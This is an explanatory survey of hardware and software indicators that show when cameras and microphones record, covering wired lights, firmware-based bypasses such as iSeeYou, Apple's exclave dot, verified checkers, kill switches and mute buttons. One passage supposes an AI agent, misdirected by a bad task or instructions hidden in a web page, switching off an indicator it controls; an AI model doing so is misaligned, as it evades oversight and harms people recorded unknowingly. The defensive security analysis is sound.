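# Tamper-resistant hardware indicators that an AI system is recording or acting

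## What a hardware indicator is and whom it must convince

A hardware indicator is a light, sound, screen mark or signed message that shows when a device is doing something people may want to know about. The most familiar one is the small light beside a laptop's camera, which comes on when the camera runs. People who see the light off conclude that the camera is not filming. That conclusion depends on the coupling, the link that turns the indicator on whenever the activity starts. Engineers can build the coupling in several ways, and anyone who wants to film in secret has a reason to break it.

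### How a camera and its light come on

When someone joins a video call, the calling program must ask the operating system for access to the camera. The operating system checks whether the user has allowed that program to use the camera. Its kernel, the core that normally controls all other software, then sends commands to the camera. In many webcams, those commands go first to the firmware, a small program that runs inside the camera and controls it. The firmware sets up the sensor, the chip that turns light into image data, and the images travel back to the calling program. Some laptops attach the sensor more directly. For one class of Windows machines, Microsoft requires a dedicated image link from each camera sensor to the main chip and allows a separate control line and signal pins beside it.

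The light can get its signal at any point along this route. A maker can run it from the same power supply as the sensor, so that no program controls it. Firmware or the kernel can also switch it. For Linux, a widely used open-source kernel, de Goede (2023) wrote code that turns a camera's privacy light on when the sensor starts to stream images and off when it stops. The code is shared, so the driver for each sensor model need not repeat it, and it disables the interface through which other programs could set the light. Jones (2025), in *leds*, a message to the kernel's developers, accepted part of a series of changes meant to extend this scheme to more laptops with Arm processors.

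The safety of each arrangement depends on privilege, meaning how much control software has over the rest of the machine. A video-call program has little privilege, a program with "root" rights (those of the most powerful user account) has much more, and the kernel has more still. Software can generally override anything that runs with less privilege, so a light that the kernel controls is safe from the video-call program but not from an intruder who has taken over the kernel. Firmware doesn't fit neatly into this ranking, and some camera lights have failed for that reason, as *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed for an older MacBook camera.

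### Two promises

A maker can attach two promises to a camera light:

- If the sensor is on, the light is on.
- If the light is on, the sensor is on.

Microsoft's *Camera Driver Usage Indicator Manual Test*, a hardware test for Windows machines, checks that the light is on while the camera streams and off while it does not. In *Security Monitor for Mobile Devices*, a doctoral thesis on phones, Mirzamohammadi (2020) writes such guarantees as logical rules. A "one-way" notification guarantees only that the indicator is on whenever the sensor is on (*sensor on → indicator on*). A "two-way" notification also guarantees that the sensor is on whenever the indicator is on (*sensor on ↔ indicator on*).

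People mostly rely on the first promise, "if the sensor is on, the light is on", in its equivalent form, "if the light is off, the sensor is off". Seeing that the light is off lets someone relax in front of a laptop. Two of the four possible combinations break a promise: sensor on with light off, and sensor off with light on.

| | Sensor on | Sensor off |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | Correct: the camera is running and the light shows it | False signal: the light shows activity that is not happening |
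| Light off | Missed signal: the camera is running and nothing shows it | Correct: the camera is idle and the light is dark |

For privacy, a missed signal is worse than a false one. With no hint that anything is wrong, a person goes on undressing or discussing her health in front of a camera she believes is idle, and she cannot get the images back once they have left the machine. A false signal causes her some worry, and she perhaps spends a minute closing programs.

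False signals still do harm. Mirzamohammadi points out that an attacker who triggers many of them can tire users out until they ignore the light, which then no longer protects them even when it is accurate.

Keeping both promises is hard because the sensor and the light are separate parts, and software switches them one after the other. If the light comes on first, it is briefly on while the sensor is off; if the sensor comes on first, it briefly runs without the light. A designer who cares only about the first promise, that the light is on whenever the sensor is, can turn the light on slightly early and off slightly late. Viola, the system that Mirzamohammadi describes, keeps both promises by holding back whichever command arrives first and then carrying out the two together with interrupts disabled.

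### The trusted base

The trusted base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the indicator to be reliable. A part counts as trusted because the indicator depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust. If the light runs off the sensor's own power, the base may be little more than the light, some wiring and whoever designed and assembled them. If the Linux kernel switches the light, the base includes the whole kernel, since a flaw almost anywhere in it could give an intruder control of the code that switches the light.

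A smaller base is easier to check because there is less to read and test, and because mathematical proof of correctness becomes practical. The Linux kernel under Android has millions of lines of code. Mirzamohammadi reports that it accounted for 4 percent of the bugs found in Android in 2014, 9 percent in 2015 and 44 percent in 2016. (Some of that rise may reflect where people were looking.)

Viola inspects each command that would change the state of the sensor or the light. If a command would break the one-way promise, Viola blocks it and restarts the device. One version runs inside the kernel, so it depends on the kernel being trustworthy. Another runs in a hypervisor, a typically smaller layer of software beneath the kernel, which removes the kernel and its device drivers from the trusted base. A computer-checked proof covers the tool that turns the promise into working checks. The design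 still relies on the hardware, correct descriptions of each sensor and light, and the unproved program that produces the final machine code.

An on-screen indicator can also have a small trusted base. Apple's MacBook Neo laptop has no separate camera light and shows a green dot on its display. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera* (2026) describes the worry that malicious software with enough privilege could paint over the dot. Apple therefore runs the indicator in an exclave, a part of the system isolated from the kernel, which draws the dot directly onto the screen hardware. According to Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, the design aims to prevent untrusted software, "even with root or kernel privileges", from using the camera without the dot appearing.

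Daring Fireball quotes the developer Guilherme Rambo, who considers this almost as secure as a hardware light and adds that it also covers the microphone. In *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier recommends the Daring Fireball review and says he also thinks the system is well designed. Both are giving opinions of the design, since neither reports testing it.

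### Who may want the light dark

No trusted base is good or bad in general, because different people can reach different parts of it. Four parties matter here.

Most of the designs above are meant to stop a remote intruder, who works over a network and tries to gain privilege on someone else's machine. Mirzamohammadi ranks attackers by what they control. The kernel version of Viola stops those with an ordinary app's rights or with root, and the hypervisor version also stops those who control the kernel. Neither version stops an attacker who controls the hypervisor, alters the hardware, or can replace the system software on a device that does not verify it at start-up. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that attackers have no physical access.

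That assumption fails when the adversary is the device's owner, such as a wearer of smart glasses who wants to film other people without their knowledge. A light that shares the sensor's power supply can resist every remote intruder, but the owner can still cover it. Better protection against intruders doesn't help much here, because the owner has physical access to the device and as much time as they need to tamper with it.

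According to Do and colleagues, many people also see device manufacturers as "honest but curious", meaning that they stay within the law and normal business practice but have strong incentives to collect data. A manufacturer doesn't need to break the coupling, because it decides what the coupling is. Apple's claim for the MacBook Neo concerns untrusted software, which presumably doesn't include Apple's own. The design can therefore withstand an intruder in the kernel and still depend entirely on trust in Apple.

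Microsoft's rules for camera lights are a milder example of the same power. Some computers have a dedicated AI chip that uses the main camera to sense whether a person is present, and Microsoft sets different requirements for the light when only that chip is using the camera. There may be a good reason for this, since a light that is always on carries no information. But the companies that design the machine make the decision, and the person in view has no say. A lens cover would block the camera even if the manufacturer wanted to watch, but it doesn't protect a guest if the owner leaves it open.

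The fourth party is an AI agent running on the device. Unlike an intruder, it does not need to break in, because the user has installed it and given it rights. It also does not need anything like a human wish for secrecy. A badly specified task, or instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page, might be enough to make it switch off a light it can control. An agent with only an ordinary program's rights cannot switch off a light controlled by the kernel, but an intruder who has seized the kernel can. The agent could too if someone gave it kernel privileges, which people may do for convenience.

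### Who has to be convinced

The user is the easiest audience to serve. Mirzamohammadi argues for indicators on the grounds that users can judge whether a sensor ought to be on. A user expects the camera to run when she has opened a camera program, so a light at any other time is a warning, and she can turn the device off. Microsoft tells Windows users that the camera light comes on when the camera is active, and that machines without a light show a notice on the screen.

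Even this audience can miss the signal. A user cannot see a light when the phone is in a pocket, and phones often use the same light to announce messages. A user can notice sound or vibration without seeing the phone, but these interfere with what the microphone or motion sensor is recording. A user may also see the indicator and not believe it. Do and colleagues note that people distrust the mute buttons on smart speakers even when a mechanism fully prevents capture, because the button does not make clear how the mechanism works.

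A bystander is someone near the device who neither owns nor operates it. She does not know what the owner has just opened, may not know that the device contains a camera, and cannot look through its settings. She also cannot see a notice on a screen that faces the owner. Do and colleagues exclude other people's devices from their scope, so a design that meets their goals could still give a visitor no information about what the device is doing.

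An overseer is a person or body responsible for checking what an AI system does, often from a distance, such as a company's security team or a regulator. A remote overseer cannot see a light on the device and needs a message instead. Because ordinary software can easily write a false message, the message must carry a signature that the software being checked cannot produce, and the overseer must trust the hardware that signs it.

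### From cameras to AI agents

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI that can plan to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* more briefly describes a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools when a goal requires them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) decline to choose among the definitions and instead apply working criteria, including the ability to change things on a computer and to make at least three tool calls unaided. Here, an AI agent means what these descriptions share, an AI system that takes actions through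 software or machines and does not only give answers.

Some agents already use cameras. OpenClaw's *Camera capture* documents how an agent can take photos and short clips through a user's phones and computers. Access depends on a user setting, which is off by default on Macs, Linux machines and new Android installations but on by default on iPhones. The software can check which way a motorized camera is pointing. This briefly opens a live stream, which lights the privacy indicator even though the software keeps no images. By the definitions above, this is not a false signal, because the sensor was on.

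A camera's indicator light does not show who turned the camera on, or why. A user could expect the camera to run only when she had opened a camera program, but that rule stops working once an agent can open the camera for her when she did not choose to. She has few other signs to go by, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they examined do not disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI.

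An indicator that works for a camera may not work for an agent that is observing, acting or sending data out. A camera is an unusually easy case because every image has to come from one sensor, which needs power and a command to start, so engineers have an obvious place to attach a light. An agent can observe without a sensor, by reading files or the contents of the screen. Its actions can range from deleting a document to placing an order, and no single component switches on for all of them. Outgoing data does have to pass through network hardware, but legitimate traffic keeps that hardware busy most of the day. A light attached there would be on almost constantly, and would look the same during a routine backup as during exfiltration (sending data out of a system without permission).

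## Tying the light to the sensor

A camera has one sensor to attach a light to, but engineers can still attach it badly. They can wire the light to a line that the sensor needs, let the camera's firmware switch it, or replace it with a mark that software draws on the screen. The choice largely determines how much of the machine an intruder must control to run the camera with no indicator showing.

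### A light on the sensor's own wiring

Laptop cameras typically contain two chips: the sensor, and a controller that runs the firmware and passes the images to the computer. In the simplest wired design, the light comes on like this:

1. A program's request for video reaches the controller.
2. The controller switches on one output line.
3. That line turns on the sensor's power supply and the light together.
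4. When the video ends, the controller switches the line off, and both lose power.

The firmware still controls when the camera runs, but a single line drives both the sensor and the light, so it cannot turn on one without the other. An intruder who controlled the calling program, the kernel and the firmware could start the camera, but the light would still come on. Running the camera without the light would require physical work on the machine, most likely by its owner.

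Brocker and Checkoway recommend this kind of design for new cameras and describe some alternatives. The light can follow the line that holds the sensor in reset, a state in which it captures nothing. Reset wipes the sensor's settings, so the controller has to send them again (usually a few dozen bytes) and the camera starts slightly late. Alternatively, a small circuit can monitor the timing signals the sensor sends with each image and keep the light on while they keep changing. This ties the light directly to the flow of images, but software can often change what a sensor's signals mean, so the designer has to choose a signal whose meaning is fixed.

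Makers who put the sensor and controller on a single chip have fewer options, because they dislike reserving a connecting pin for one purpose. Even then, Brocker and Checkoway expect the sensor would usually have its own power connection, which could drive a light.

A wired light can also fail without an intruder. If it burns out, the camera keeps working and nothing shows that it is on. One reader of Schneier's blog suggests a detector that confirms the light is shining before the camera gets any power. The reader concedes that a camera that stops working when its light fails comes close to planned obsolescence.

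### A light that the firmware switches

In a firmware-controlled design, the controller receives the same request, but its firmware starts the sensor with one command and turns on the light with another. With the maker's firmware, the light appears to work exactly like a wired one. But only the firmware links the two commands, so an intruder who controls it can run the camera without the light.

When firmware controls the light, how hard it is for an intruder to record with the light off depends on who can replace that firmware. If the camera accepts only firmware signed with the maker's cryptographic key, the intruder needs that key or a flaw in the camera's code. If the camera accepts new firmware from any program on the computer, the intruder only has to get a program running there.

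Some makers have deliberately offered separate control of the light. Brocker and Checkoway mention a Logitech webcam with a setting that turned it off. They call such settings a very bad idea, because malicious software can reach any control that the user can. Some people want the setting because they dislike having the light on while they record, which Brocker and Checkoway don't find compelling. The better reason is that anti-theft software, which photographs whoever is using a stolen laptop, works best if the thief doesn't know about it.

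### iSeeYou

The camera that Brocker and Checkoway broke, Apple's first-generation built-in iSight, was supposed to have a wired light. Apple fitted the camera to the iMac G5 and to early Intel-based iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros until roughly 2008. *iSights Spying on Their Users Without Warning* (2014), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes reporting by Ashkan Soltani and Timothy B. Lee, who describe a "hardware interlock" meant to ensure that the camera could not turn on without alerting the owner. In the same passage, Checkoway credits Apple with "some amount of effort" to make the light come on whenever the camera took images.

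People who broke into other people's computers also believed that the interlock worked. In a 2013 forum thread that Brocker and Checkoway cite, someone asked how to turn off a victim's camera light, and others replied that it was impossible because the light was part of the hardware. Some suggested lying to the victim about why the light was on. So the belief that the light was hard-wired seems to have given victims some protection, whether or not it was true.

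The iSight's light was wired to the same line that put the sensor into standby. The light was off during standby and on otherwise, so with Apple's firmware the light and sensor always changed together. But the firmware could change a setting to stop the line from putting the sensor into standby, and any ordinary program on the computer could install new firmware on the camera. A program could therefore keep the sensor running with the light off.

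To demonstrate this, Brocker and Checkoway wrote a program, also called iSeeYou, that captured video on a white MacBook while the light stayed dark. It ran from an ordinary user account, without root rights. They assumed the attacker could already run a program on the victim's machine outside the App Sandbox (Apple's system for confining apps). The remote-control tools used for this kind of spying already run this way, so the assumption is modest.

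The researchers studied only one generation of cameras from one maker, and they make no claim about the security of Apple's later FaceTime cameras. According to the news site Technical.ly, the Washington Post called the paper the "first public confirmation" that such spying on MacBook users was possible. The researchers reported the flaw to Apple in July 2013. Apple employees followed up several times but did not tell them of any plan to fix it.

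The flaw is easy to confuse with a scandal involving the same cameras. From 2008 the Lower Merion School District gave its students MacBooks with remote administration software, and officials used it to capture more than 30,000 images over 18 months. TidBITS's *What’s New in Apple’s Platform Security Guide* says that this scandal brought the reprogrammable light to public attention. But according to Brocker and Checkoway, the light worked as intended and flashed briefly each time the software took a picture. They add that the officials obtained the pictures through a theft-tracking feature, a use for which a hidden camera seems reasonable.

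A light that exactly follows the sensor stays on only as long as it takes to capture a photograph, and this brief flash is a limitation of any such design. A maker could keep the light on for a few seconds longer, but during those seconds it would falsely indicate that the sensor was still on.

### Defences for old cameras and new ones

Brocker and Checkoway compared four defences, including their own iSightDefender, an addition to the Mac's kernel that blocks attempts to replace the camera's firmware.

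| Defence | Usable on machines already sold | Stops an ordinary program | Stops a program with root rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the firmware | Yes | No | No |
| App Sandbox | Yes | In some cases | No |
| iSightDefender | Yes | Yes | No |

Better firmware does not help, because the controller chip accepts replacement firmware no matter what it is running. The App Sandbox restricts only programs that opt into it, and attackers have little reason to opt in. iSightDefender stops ordinary programs, but an intruder with root access can alter the kernel and remove it. Owners of these machines therefore had no complete software fix, and they could not install the only full fix in the table.

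For new cameras, the two researchers advise makers to wire the light properly and also to protect the firmware. They recommend that the camera:

- hold its firmware in permanent memory from the factory;
- use a controller that can refuse unwanted replacements;
- accept only signed updates;
- take update requests only from administrators.

A properly wired light would still come on if someone replaced the camera's firmware. The extra protection is there because a camera with rewritten firmware can do other harm. In a second experiment, Brocker and Checkoway made the iSight act as a keyboard and type commands into the computer.

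### The same failure in 2024

Ten years after the iSeeYou paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference, the security researcher Andrey Konovalov demonstrated a similar failure on a Lenovo laptop. The technology writer sk, in *Researcher Finds Malware Can Remotely Disable Webcam LED On ThinkPad X230*, reports that Konovalov turned off the camera light without physical access to the machine. Thinkst's *Lights Out* (2024), a catalogue entry for his talk, attributes the failure to the camera's firmware, which software on the laptop could rewrite to keep the light off during recording. The entry says that a few classic ThinkPad models used this camera module.

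Two cases, both involving old machines, are too few to establish a failure rate. But the two companies bought or designed their cameras separately and ended up with the same weakness, so the mistake probably wasn't peculiar to Apple. Buyers also can't tell a light on the sensor's power line from one controlled by rewritable firmware, because both look the same from the front of the laptop and behave correctly when no one is attacking them.

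### A mark on the screen

Phones generally have no separate camera light. Instead, the operating system uses ordinary software to display an indicator. When an app requests the camera, one system program opens the sensor and notes which app is using it. Another reads that note and draws a dot at the edge of the screen. An intruder who controls either program may be able to keep the dot from appearing. This can require less access than controlling the kernel, and it requires no access to the camera's firmware.

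Apple introduced such indicators on iPhones with iOS 14 in September 2020, using green for the camera and orange for the microphone. Steffin and Classen (2025), in *Modern iOS Security Features*, examined the original version on an older iPhone and found it easy to circumvent once an intruder had compromised the phone. It could show when apps used the camera through the normal route, but it depended on a highly exposed system program that many apps could communicate with. Smalley, in *Research*, reports that commercial spyware can hide both indicators, although the news site AppleInsider notes that the phone must already be compromised.

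### Apple's exclave mark

Apple's later design still draws a dot on the screen, but the ordinary system no longer controls when it appears. iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature keeps your camera and microphone more* reports that Guilherme Rambo identified the M4 iPad Pro as the first device to use this design, called Secure Indicator Light. *Apple Exclaves*, on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes an analysis by the writer Random Augustine, who found that exclaves are not active on chips before the M4 and A18. Older iPhones and iPads therefore cannot gain this protection through an update. In March 2026, Apple documented the indicator for the MacBook Neo, which has an A18 Pro chip.

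The isolation starts with memory. On most computers the kernel maintains the tables that determine which program can read or change which part of memory, so whoever controls the kernel can reach nearly everything. On recent Apple chips, according to Steffin and Classen, a component more privileged than the main kernel, the Secure Page Table Monitor, has sole authority to change what each block of memory may be used for. It keeps the main kernel out of the exclaves' memory, and a second, much smaller kernel runs the exclaves.

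The exclaves share the device's main processor cores with other software, unlike the Secure Enclave, which The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* (2025) describes as a separate processing unit with its own operating system.

The main kernel can still request the camera, but only through a fixed interface. As far as the public record shows, the steps are:

1. An app's request for the camera or microphone reaches the main kernel.
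2. The kernel sends a request across the boundary to start the sensor.
3. Code on the isolated side starts the sensor and causes the mark to appear.
4. The mark reaches the screen by a route that the main kernel does not control.

The evidence for the third step is a comment in Apple's published source code that the request to start a sensor will also "cause any indicators to display". The fourth step is less certain because Apple has redacted the relevant code, so Steffin and Classen could not determine how the mark is drawn. From the names of other components, they suspect that the isolated code communicates directly with the chip that runs the display. If so, they conclude, the mark is significantly harder to tamper with than the old one.

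A reader of Schneier's blog, citing a son who worked on the system at Apple, says it also checks for a connected physical screen before relying on the dot. The claim is second-hand, but such a check would prevent the system from relying on a dot that nobody could see because no screen was attached.

Apple says a combination of system software and "dedicated silicon elements" in the chip protects against kernel-level intruders, but it does not explain which part does what. To cause a missed signal, an intruder would apparently need to control the isolated code that handles sensors and the mark, or something beneath it, such as the smaller kernel or the memory monitor.

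No outsider appears to have published a way around the exclave mark, and none has published a test confirming Apple's claim. Some researchers have begun to examine the parts underneath. In Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?*, Stefan Esser reports that the smaller kernel lacks some common protections, although he believes the weakness he examined is not exploitable. Recon's *Beyond XNU* (2026) announces a conference talk on how security researchers can audit exclaves, which suggests that this work is at an early stage. The lack of a public bypass is only weak evidence that the mark is secure, because few people have had the tools to search for one and Apple has published only part of the code.

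### Does it equal a wired light?

In the first version of his MacBook Neo review, John Gruber of Daring Fireball presumed that a dedicated light was significantly more secure than a dot on the display. He now says that presumption was wrong. Rambo, whose account Gruber relies on, makes a slightly weaker claim.

Many readers of Schneier's post were not persuaded and objected mainly to the exclave mark's complexity. One quoted his own maxim back to him, "the worst enemy of security is complexity". The mark has a much larger trusted base than a light on the camera's power line, since it depends on the isolated code, the smaller kernel, the memory monitor, the display hardware and Apple's process for updating all of this. Another concern was that a government might force Apple to disable the mark. There is no evidence that this has happened, but Apple can presumably change exclave code on devices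 it has already sold, whereas a software update cannot change how a light is wired.

Another weakness is that the dot shares the screen with other content, whereas a separate light sits on a part of the laptop that is usually black. The menu bar is transparent by default, so a green dot can end up on a green background, though a thick black border seems to help (Screaming At My Screen, *MacBook Neo camera indicator*, 2026). Apple's claim also implies that other software cannot paint over the dot a moment after it appears, a risk that worried one of Schneier's readers. The drawing code is secret, so outsiders have to take this on trust.

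The exclave mark does, however, cover the microphone, as Vesselin Bontchev reminded Schneier's readers. Brocker and Checkoway noted in 2014 that laptop microphones generally had no indicator, although stand-alone USB microphones commonly did. A maker could wire a second light to the microphone, but in practice the choice is often between a mark on the screen and no indicator at all.

For the camera alone, the critics have the better argument, because a light on the sensor's power line depends on fewer things, none of them software. This holds only for lights that are actually wired that way. The iSight had a physical light on a physical line, and an ordinary program defeated it. Apple says the exclave mark resists an intruder who controls the kernel. If that is right, a dot drawn by software is safer than some hardware lights. An indicator's security depends on whether an intruder can rewrite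 anything between the sensor and the signal.

### Viola and what its authors proved

Apple asks users to trust a design they can't inspect. Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani (2016) had a similar goal, but they published the code for Viola, their command-checking prototype for phones, and the proof for the tool that turns a guarantee into working checks.

A developer writes a short rule, such as "if the microphone is recording, the light is blinking", and describes how each device responds to commands. The tool is a compiler, a program that translates code from one form into another, and it turns the rule into checks that the phone can run. It is written in Coq, a system in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

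They proved that the translated check rejects every command that would break the rule and allows all others. CompCert, an existing compiler with its own proof of correctness, carries out the next stage of the translation.

Viola slowed the phones only slightly. Mirzamohammadi found that one command to the camera of a Nexus 5 phone took about 2 microseconds normally and 8 with Viola in the kernel. Viola had to step in only about once every 19.3 milliseconds while the camera ran, so the added delay was roughly 0.03 percent of the running time. The camera's frame rate changed negligibly at every resolution, as did the rate at which a second phone, a Galaxy Nexus, captured audio. Even the most demanding version of the checks added less than 0.1 watts to the power used for video recording.

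The evidence is thinner for the version that runs beneath the kernel, the one comparable to Apple's exclaves. The two phones could not run it, so Mirzamohammadi tried it on a development board with simple lights and estimated its effect on a phone camera by adding an artificial delay of 6.7 microseconds to each check. The estimate showed no loss of frame rate, but it covers only speed, not how well the stronger version would protect a real camera in a finished phone.

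The proof does not cover the software that intercepts the commands. The stronger version also depends on the layer beneath the kernel being sound, and the prototype used an ordinary, unverified one. Of the proof's other assumptions, the accuracy of the device descriptions matters most, given how the iSight failed. Developers wrote these descriptions by hand, and for a sensor they only had to describe the few settings that turn it on, which saves a lot of work on a complicated camera. But the iSight failed because of a setting that changed how the sensor responded to its standby line. If a description left out a setting like that, the proof would still be valid, but the camera could still run with its light off.

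The unproved part turned out to have a gap. According to Mirzamohammadi's thesis, an earlier published version of Viola did not fully protect against commands from different processes arriving at nearly the same time. Each command could pass its own check, but together they could leave the sensor on and the light off. The later version handles commands one at a time.

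## Switches and shutters that cut the sensor off

A switch or shutter cuts off a sensor's power or signal, or blocks its view, so there is nothing to record. It works even when the owner is asleep or in another room. An indicator light, however well wired, leaves the camera able to film and helps only if someone sees it. An intruder who controls both the kernel and the firmware still can't make a camera record while its power is cut off.

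A switch or shutter protects the user only while it cuts off the sensor. Someone who opens a shutter for a video call still needs an indicator to know what the camera is doing and whether it keeps filming after the call.

### Covering the lens

The simplest way to cut off a camera is to put tape or a sliding cover over the lens. The cover is the only part that has to be trusted, and anyone can check it by looking. Do and colleagues argue that people trust covers because everyone understands that an opaque object blocks a line of sight. Microphones have no equally good cover, because sound travels through and around most barriers.

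Webcam covers mostly fail because people forget to put them back. Do and colleagues report that most people who cover their webcams by hand say they sometimes forget. Their prototype, Smart Webcam Cover, is a film over the lens that stays opaque unless a current runs through it. The user presses a button to make it clear, and a separate detector turns it opaque again when the camera's light goes off. If an intruder records with the light off, the film blocks the view, so the user is protected even without seeing a warning. The detector has no data connection to the laptop, so a remote intruder can't reach it.

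Twenty people who already used webcam covers tried the prototype and trusted it more than a manual cover. The experiment measured whether they believed the camera would be covered when they wanted it to be, but did not test whether anyone could defeat the film, which presumably stays clear while the camera's light is on.

### Switches that cut the power

A kill switch is a physical switch that cuts a sensor's power or signal, and it works for microphones as well as cameras. The computer maker Purism fits them to its Librem products. According to Purism's *Hardware Kill Switches*, two of its laptops each have one switch for the camera and microphone and another for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. A user's review of an earlier model, the University at Buffalo's *Purism Librem 13v3* (2018), describes switches that physically disconnect the hardware from the motherboard. According to Purism's *Kill Switches*,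 the Librem 5 phone has a third switch for the modem, which connects it to the mobile network.

Most phones offer only airplane mode, a software setting. Purism points out that a modem can often run independently of the main processor and operating system, so the setting can't guarantee that the modem is off.

Suppose someone takes a Librem 5 into a private meeting and turns off only the camera and microphone switch. The phone's own camera and microphone can no longer record, but its satellite positioning, motion sensors, and light and proximity sensors still work. The phone can log where the meeting took place, when someone picked it up and when the room went dark, and it can send all of this over the mobile network. Purism, the phone's maker, warns that such sensors can be "surprisingly revealing" to a skilled analyst.

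The phone has no separate switch for these sensors. It cuts them off only when all three switches are off, a state Purism calls Lockdown Mode, and the owner then can't make calls or go online. Turning off only the two network switches would stop data from leaving during the meeting, but the phone could save a recording and send it later. The switches also don't affect microphones in other people's phones.

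A kill switch protects only against the sensors it disconnects. Someone who wants to keep a conversation private has to think of every other sensor that could reveal something about it, and the label on the switch doesn't list them.

### A microphone that goes off with the lid

Apple avoids the problem of forgetting by linking the disconnection to something laptop owners do anyway. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes how it works:

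1. A sensor detects that the lid has closed, for example from the angle of the hinge.
2. The sensor sends an electrical signal to a simple circuit that no software can reprogram.
3. Within about half a second, the circuit cuts either the lines that carry sound data to the main chip or an input that the microphone needs.

Apple says the microphone disconnect is designed to stop any software, including the kernel and the device's firmware, from using the microphone while the lid is closed. Where the lid sensor needs calibration, Apple permanently locks the important settings at the factory so that an intruder can't later change what counts as closed. The camera stays connected because the closed lid already blocks its view.

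MacRumors (2018) reported Apple's microphone disconnect when the company first described it in a security guide. All Apple laptops with the company's own processors now have it, as do iPads from 2020 onwards, where it takes effect when the owner closes a compatible case. Some Intel-based laptops also have it, but Apple's list of models that do it "in hardware alone" omits larger ones from before 2019, so software presumably played some part on those machines.

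The feature does nothing while the laptop is open, which is when people usually sit and talk in front of it.

### Mute buttons on smart speakers

A smart speaker that waits for a wake word keeps its microphones on all day, so the mute button is the owner's main protection. The button cuts the circuit on some speakers and only disables listening in software on others, depending on the maker and sometimes the model.

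Amazon has the clearest documentation. *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* states that the button on an Echo speaker disconnects power to the microphones and turns on a red light. Some independent evidence for this comes from Hackaday (2021), which reports that a hobbyist took apart an Echo Flex and even opened some of its chips. The parts were simple logic circuits, and the red light appeared to come on when the microphone had no power. This was one person's analysis of one model, but few other mute buttons seem to have had even that much outside checking.

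Amazon also sets rules for other companies that build its Alexa assistant into their products. *AVS UX for Product Buttons* requires a hardware button that removes power from all microphones and cameras. For televisions, however, the rules require the remote control's microphone to keep working when the set's own microphones are off. For Amazon's earphones, *Mute the Microphone on Echo Buds with the Alexa App* explains how to mute the microphone in a phone app but does not mention cutting the power.

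Google says a switch on the back of its Nest Hub Max display physically turns off the microphones and camera. The Nest Wifi point, a combined speaker and Wi-Fi extender, also has a switch, but Google's *Turn off the voice assistant on Nest Wifi point* says only that the switch prevents the device from listening or responding. The switch could do this by cutting a circuit or by sending a software command.

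Evidence on Apple's HomePod is even more limited. Android Authority's *Poll* describes the microphone switch on Echo, Nest and HomePod devices as "sometimes virtual" but does not specify which devices.

The Echo's red light shows that the microphones are off, whereas a camera light shows that the camera is on, so different faults are dangerous. If the red light burns out, the owner may think the speaker is listening when it isn't, which does little harm. It is more dangerous for the light to come on while the microphones still have power. Tying the light to the power supply guards against this. The owner of a Nest Wifi point can turn off its orange mute light in an app, which removes the reassurance but leaves the microphone muted.

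Many people don't rely on the mute button. Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, gave 16 smart-speaker users in Saudi Arabia tasks to complete at home and then interviewed them. Some muted their speakers, and others unplugged them or avoided speaking to them. An unplugged speaker has to restart before anyone can use it again, but its owner can see that it has no power.

Do and colleagues built Candid Mic, a microphone whose power wire runs through the hinge of a folding case, so that closing the case visibly breaks the circuit. In an experiment with 16 people who worried about secret recording, participants trusted it more than an ordinary smart speaker.

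### Mute buttons in meeting apps

The mute button in a video-meeting app usually doesn't cut off the microphone. For *Are You Really Muted?* (2022), Yang, West and colleagues surveyed 223 people about what they thought the button did. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether an app can access the microphone while the user is muted, but 173 said an app should have access only when the user is in a meeting and unmuted.

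The researchers then traced how ten apps handled sound from the microphone on Windows, macOS and Linux and in a web browser. They found three kinds of behaviour:

| What the app did during mute | Which apps | What the microphone indicator showed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept reading sound continuously | Cisco's Webex | On |
| Kept access, but checked only status information, such as whether the microphone was silent | Most other installed apps | On |
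| Had the browser cut off the sound | All the apps that ran in a browser | Off |

Yang and colleagues could not determine what Microsoft's Teams and Skype did. For the other installed apps, the operating system's indicator correctly showed that the app still had access to the microphone, but it looked the same whether the app was reading sound or only checking for silence. The researchers recommend that operating systems provide their own mute function, as browsers do, so that the indicator goes off when a user mutes and stays on if an app keeps listening.

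Webex also sent data to Cisco while users were muted. Once a minute it transmitted three numbers related to the loudness of the sound, though not the sound itself. The researchers played more than 180 hours of recordings into muted meetings and trained a program to recognize six activities, such as cleaning, typing and talking, from these numbers. Its average accuracy was 81.9 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. The test was easier than real life, because all the recordings were played in one room and each contained a single activity. Even so, the program often confused cooking with typing.

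Cisco changed Webex after the researchers contacted the company. In *Innovation Behind Webex Mute*, Kulkarni writes that Webex sampled the microphone to warn people who were talking while muted, and that it analysed the sound only on the user's own computer. From the January 2022 release, Webex set the loudness values to zero during mute. Kulkarni doesn't say that the sampling stopped, and the warning could hardly work without it.

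### Checking the microphone from outside

A user who trusts neither the app nor the operating system could try to check the microphone from outside the laptop. Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022), in *TickTock*, built a device that does this. The digital microphones in most laptops can't record without a clock signal, which is a steady electrical pulse. The cables and connectors that carry the signal give off weak electromagnetic waves, which a probe held against the case can pick up. Software on the laptop therefore can't hide these waves while the microphone is recording.

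The team tested 30 laptops and found the signal on 27. On those 27, they took 17,550 short measurements with the microphone recording and another 17,550 with it off. TickTock detected recording in 99.6 percent of the first group and gave no false positives in the second.

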